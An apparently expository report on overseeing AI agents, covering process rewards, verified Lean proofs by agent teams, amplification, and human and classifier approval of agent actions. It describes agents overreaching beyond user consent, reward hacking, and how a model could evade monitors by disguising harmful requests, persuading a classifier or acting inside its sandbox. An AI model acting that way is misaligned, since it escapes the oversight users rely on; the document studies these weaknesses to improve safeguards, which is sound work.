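By 2026 the usual view was that feedback on results and feedback on steps complement each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewards for results are easy to provide where a program can check them, but they don't show which step went wrong. Rewards for steps give more information, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if designers specify them badly. Another review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), says that judges of steps supplement checks on results, and that the main difficulty is getting reliable labels without having people write them all.

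One way to score a step in a solution is to have a model finish the problem from that step several times and take the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. MONA excludes such scores, along with other feedback based on results, because they can reward the first step of a hack. That risk is small for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but it could be serious for an agent that can influence how people measure its success.

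Lindner said that MONA saves some computing by training one step at a time, but that collecting approval labels probably takes more resources than this saves. But feedback on early steps can help an agent find good ways to begin, so the agent may need fewer attempts to learn a task.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for judging only results is strongest when a program can check them exactly. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can verify. A person rating one line per second without a break would need 150 days to rate all 13 million lines.

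Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The second check was necessary because Lean would also have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt in November, in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. They produced a third as much output as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. In September a researcher had occasionally told the agents what to work on, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". This time one agent led the other 999, and no person steered them. But Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the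 first proof.

Training on approval wouldn't necessarily rule out work like this. Lean can check each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the September proof, and MONA allows an immediate reward for each one that passes. The overseer would mainly have to judge which theorems were worth proving. Few people could do that well for a proof of this size, and the agents in November worked without such people.

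A proof checker gives an exact check on the proof but doesn't cover what the agents do while they write it, so Anthropic also had each action judged. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access.

### Overseers with AI assistants

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so a better result requires a better overseer. Christiano's 2014 post suggested three ways an approval-directed agent could help. Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates actions, or act as the overseer of a more powerful successor. This is *bootstrapping*, in which each agent helps people build the next. When the help takes the form of assistants who improve the overseer's ratings, researchers call it *approval-based amplification*. For the shop, it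 might work like this:

1. The owner rates simple actions without help, and training produces a first assistant.
2. She uses several copies of this assistant to judge a harder action, such as a repair to the address form. One copy tries out foreign addresses, another explains what the new code does, and a third looks for faults.
3. She combines their answers into a rating, and training on such ratings produces a second, more capable assistant.
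4. Copies of the second assistant help her judge still harder actions, and so on.

With this help, she can tell a repair that fails for foreign addresses from one that works, which she couldn't do alone. But each round relies on the previous round's answers, so errors can build up.

Suppose each rating depends on five answers and is wrong if any of them is wrong. If the first assistant is wrong 1% of the time, about 4.9% of the next round's ratings will be wrong (1 − 0.99⁵). If the second assistant learns these ratings perfectly, mistakes included, the error rate rises to 22% in the following round and 72% in the one after that. The owner could instead ask three assistants each question and use the majority answer.

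| How the owner gets each answer | First assistant's error rate | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one assistant | 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 72% |
| From a majority of three that make independent errors | 1% | 0.15% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| From a majority of three that make independent errors | 10% | 13% | 22% | 48% |
| From a majority of three that make the same errors | 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 72% |

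If errors are independent and the first assistant is wrong less than about 7% of the time, voting makes each generation more reliable than the last. Above that rate, errors grow despite the voting. Copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors, and voting can't correct those. The owner would have to find them some other way, for example by testing the repair herself.

Christiano's later proposal relied on criticism instead of voting. The agent normally acts without asking, but it occasionally sends a proposed action to a person, who scores it from −1 to 1. Other approval-directed agents help her find and weigh faults in the proposal, and a second AI system can answer any misleading argument from the first. This resembles *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The second system's answer can expose a deception, but it comes too late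 if the proposal has already threatened the person or taken over her computer. Christiano had also wanted a slightly weaker AI system to screen every message before she read it. He dropped this idea because the stronger systems might communicate with the screening system through their messages, so making it weaker would not guarantee anything.

Lightman and colleagues' study offers some evidence on how AI can help human judges. They used their network to find convincing but wrong solutions for people to label step by step, since the network learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes. In a simulation where a large network replaced the people, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. But when the researchers repeatedly retrained the network that chose the solutions, as bootstrapping would require, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting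 judges were no better. The simulation also used a large network to supervise smaller ones, whereas a human overseer may have to supervise an agent more capable than she is.

DeepSeek's training of R1 shows how reliable AI judgements remain when a model learns from them. To teach R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, varied the order of the answers, averaged the scores and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. A network then learned from 66,000 such pairs to score new answers. Repeating the comparisons reduces random errors, but not DeepSeek-V3's consistent biases. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

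## Human sign-off on the actions of deployed agents

People who use AI agents at work already approve actions one at a time when an agent requests permission. This only filters the actions the agent proposes, but it has produced a lot of data on how people judge those actions while busy with something else.

### What people see when an agent asks

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in its manual setting asks for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that normally confines the programming agent Codex to the current project and keeps it off the network. Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside.

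For agents that operate a whole computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for each kind of sensitive action, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages, with a preview or confirmation for the most serious. However, when Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed.

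Most approval requests in real products show the raw command on a single line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, and some show only the question "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Christiano wanted the overseer to know what the agent knows, but an overseer who sees only that line learns very little.

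The same paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request hadn't made the effect clear; some cases involved both. These reports can't show how often an approval request prevented damage, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

A refusal doesn't usually end the task. A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code can say what to change. If an automatic reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

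### Nearly everyone clicks yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people judge well. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one dangerous action on average.

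Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when necessary.

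That is plausible, but the interruptions seem to be mostly about getting the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers and found something similar. About 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. A rising interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that people are watching for danger.

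In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who reviewed code carefully. It was 70% among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The answers are self-reported, and people who know about incidents may be more honest about their own habits. Still, the results give little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people careful.

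### Tests with a known right answer

To measure judgement, researchers have to know which actions people should have refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

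The testers and the classifier made very different numbers of mistakes. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits the usual account of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

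Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers' own code was not at risk, so they might have been more careful on a real project. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

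An independent experiment suggests that people overlook faults even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault didn't show up in the automatic checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

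Obvious failures make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and participants were reviewing finished code rather than permission requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

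### What it costs to ask

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing every action would take her about 83 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. If the agent waits for each answer, it slows to about 209 actions an hour. If it asks about only 2% of its actions, she has ten requests to answer per hour of its work, which take her 100 seconds. She could spend a full minute on each request and use only ten minutes of the hour.

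OpenAI has published figures that allow a similar calculation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. A second agent reviewed them, approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three.

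| What the person has to judge | Requests per 500 actions | Her time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 500 | 83 minutes |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 36 | 6 minutes |
| A selected 2% | 10 | 100 seconds |
| Only what remains after automatic review | 0.15 | 1.5 seconds |

The saved time is useful only if the dangerous actions are among those she sees. Suppose one action in 500 is dangerous and the 2% selected for her review include 90% of the dangerous ones. If she refuses dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, she stops 12% of them, slightly fewer than if she had seen every action. If the extra time lets her recognise half of the dangerous actions she sees, she stops 45%. Fewer requests therefore need to come with better information about each one.

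The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends matching human checks to the risk because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It also recommends relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Developers don't seem to match their supervision closely to the risk. In the survey of 203 developers, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as writing documentation and handling security, explained 2.1%.

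### Larger decisions and irreversible ones

An agent can ask less often if the person approves a plan instead of each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes a proposal and normally can't edit the source code until the user accepts it. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, since they may only want a different design.

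A plan can also reveal a problem that no single step would. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action acceptable on its own can complete something the user has forbidden. The shop's owner might let her assistant copy the customer list into a folder and later let it share that folder with a supplier. If she judges each request separately, she may not notice that she has given away her customers' addresses. But a plan doesn't list every command, and Claude Code's first option for accepting a plan normally also turns on automatic review for the rest of the work.

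An agent can also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public API, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions an hour would ask four times an hour. But someone has to recognise these actions first. Anthropic's engineers list honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent might think a system is only for testing when other people are using it.

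The agent can also decide for itself when to ask. Christiano hoped it would do so when unsure what its overseer wanted. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be asking at the right moments. Developers in the survey most often wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

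### A model that answers for the user

Anthropic and OpenAI now also let a second model answer most requests. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
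2. For everything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it blocks the action, it considers the case again with written reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
4. If the action is still blocked, the agent tries something else. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. This precaution would be harder to take with a human overseer who wants to know why the agent is asking for approval.

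This is close to Christiano's predicted rating, except that the classifier can only block actions the agent has already chosen. It also checks whether the user has authorised the action, not whether she would endorse it after a few hours' thought. It is instructed to treat anything the agent decides by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone too far in trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies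 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which automatic permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

A product could instead learn from the user's past answers. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, one predicts permissions from a limited set of earlier decisions, and five others predict them from context such as the user's request. Past answers are a poor guide if people click by reflex. A program that approved everything would correctly predict 97% of answers in Claude Code but would never stop a dangerous action.

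Users may also not know who is approving an agent's actions. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes created an email draft without asking. Users could prevent this only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default.

When Anthropic described the design of auto mode, it called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. Its later comparison with testers doesn't contradict this, because few of the testers checked carefully, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do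 its damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need approval. A person reviewing the same requests would have the same difficulty.
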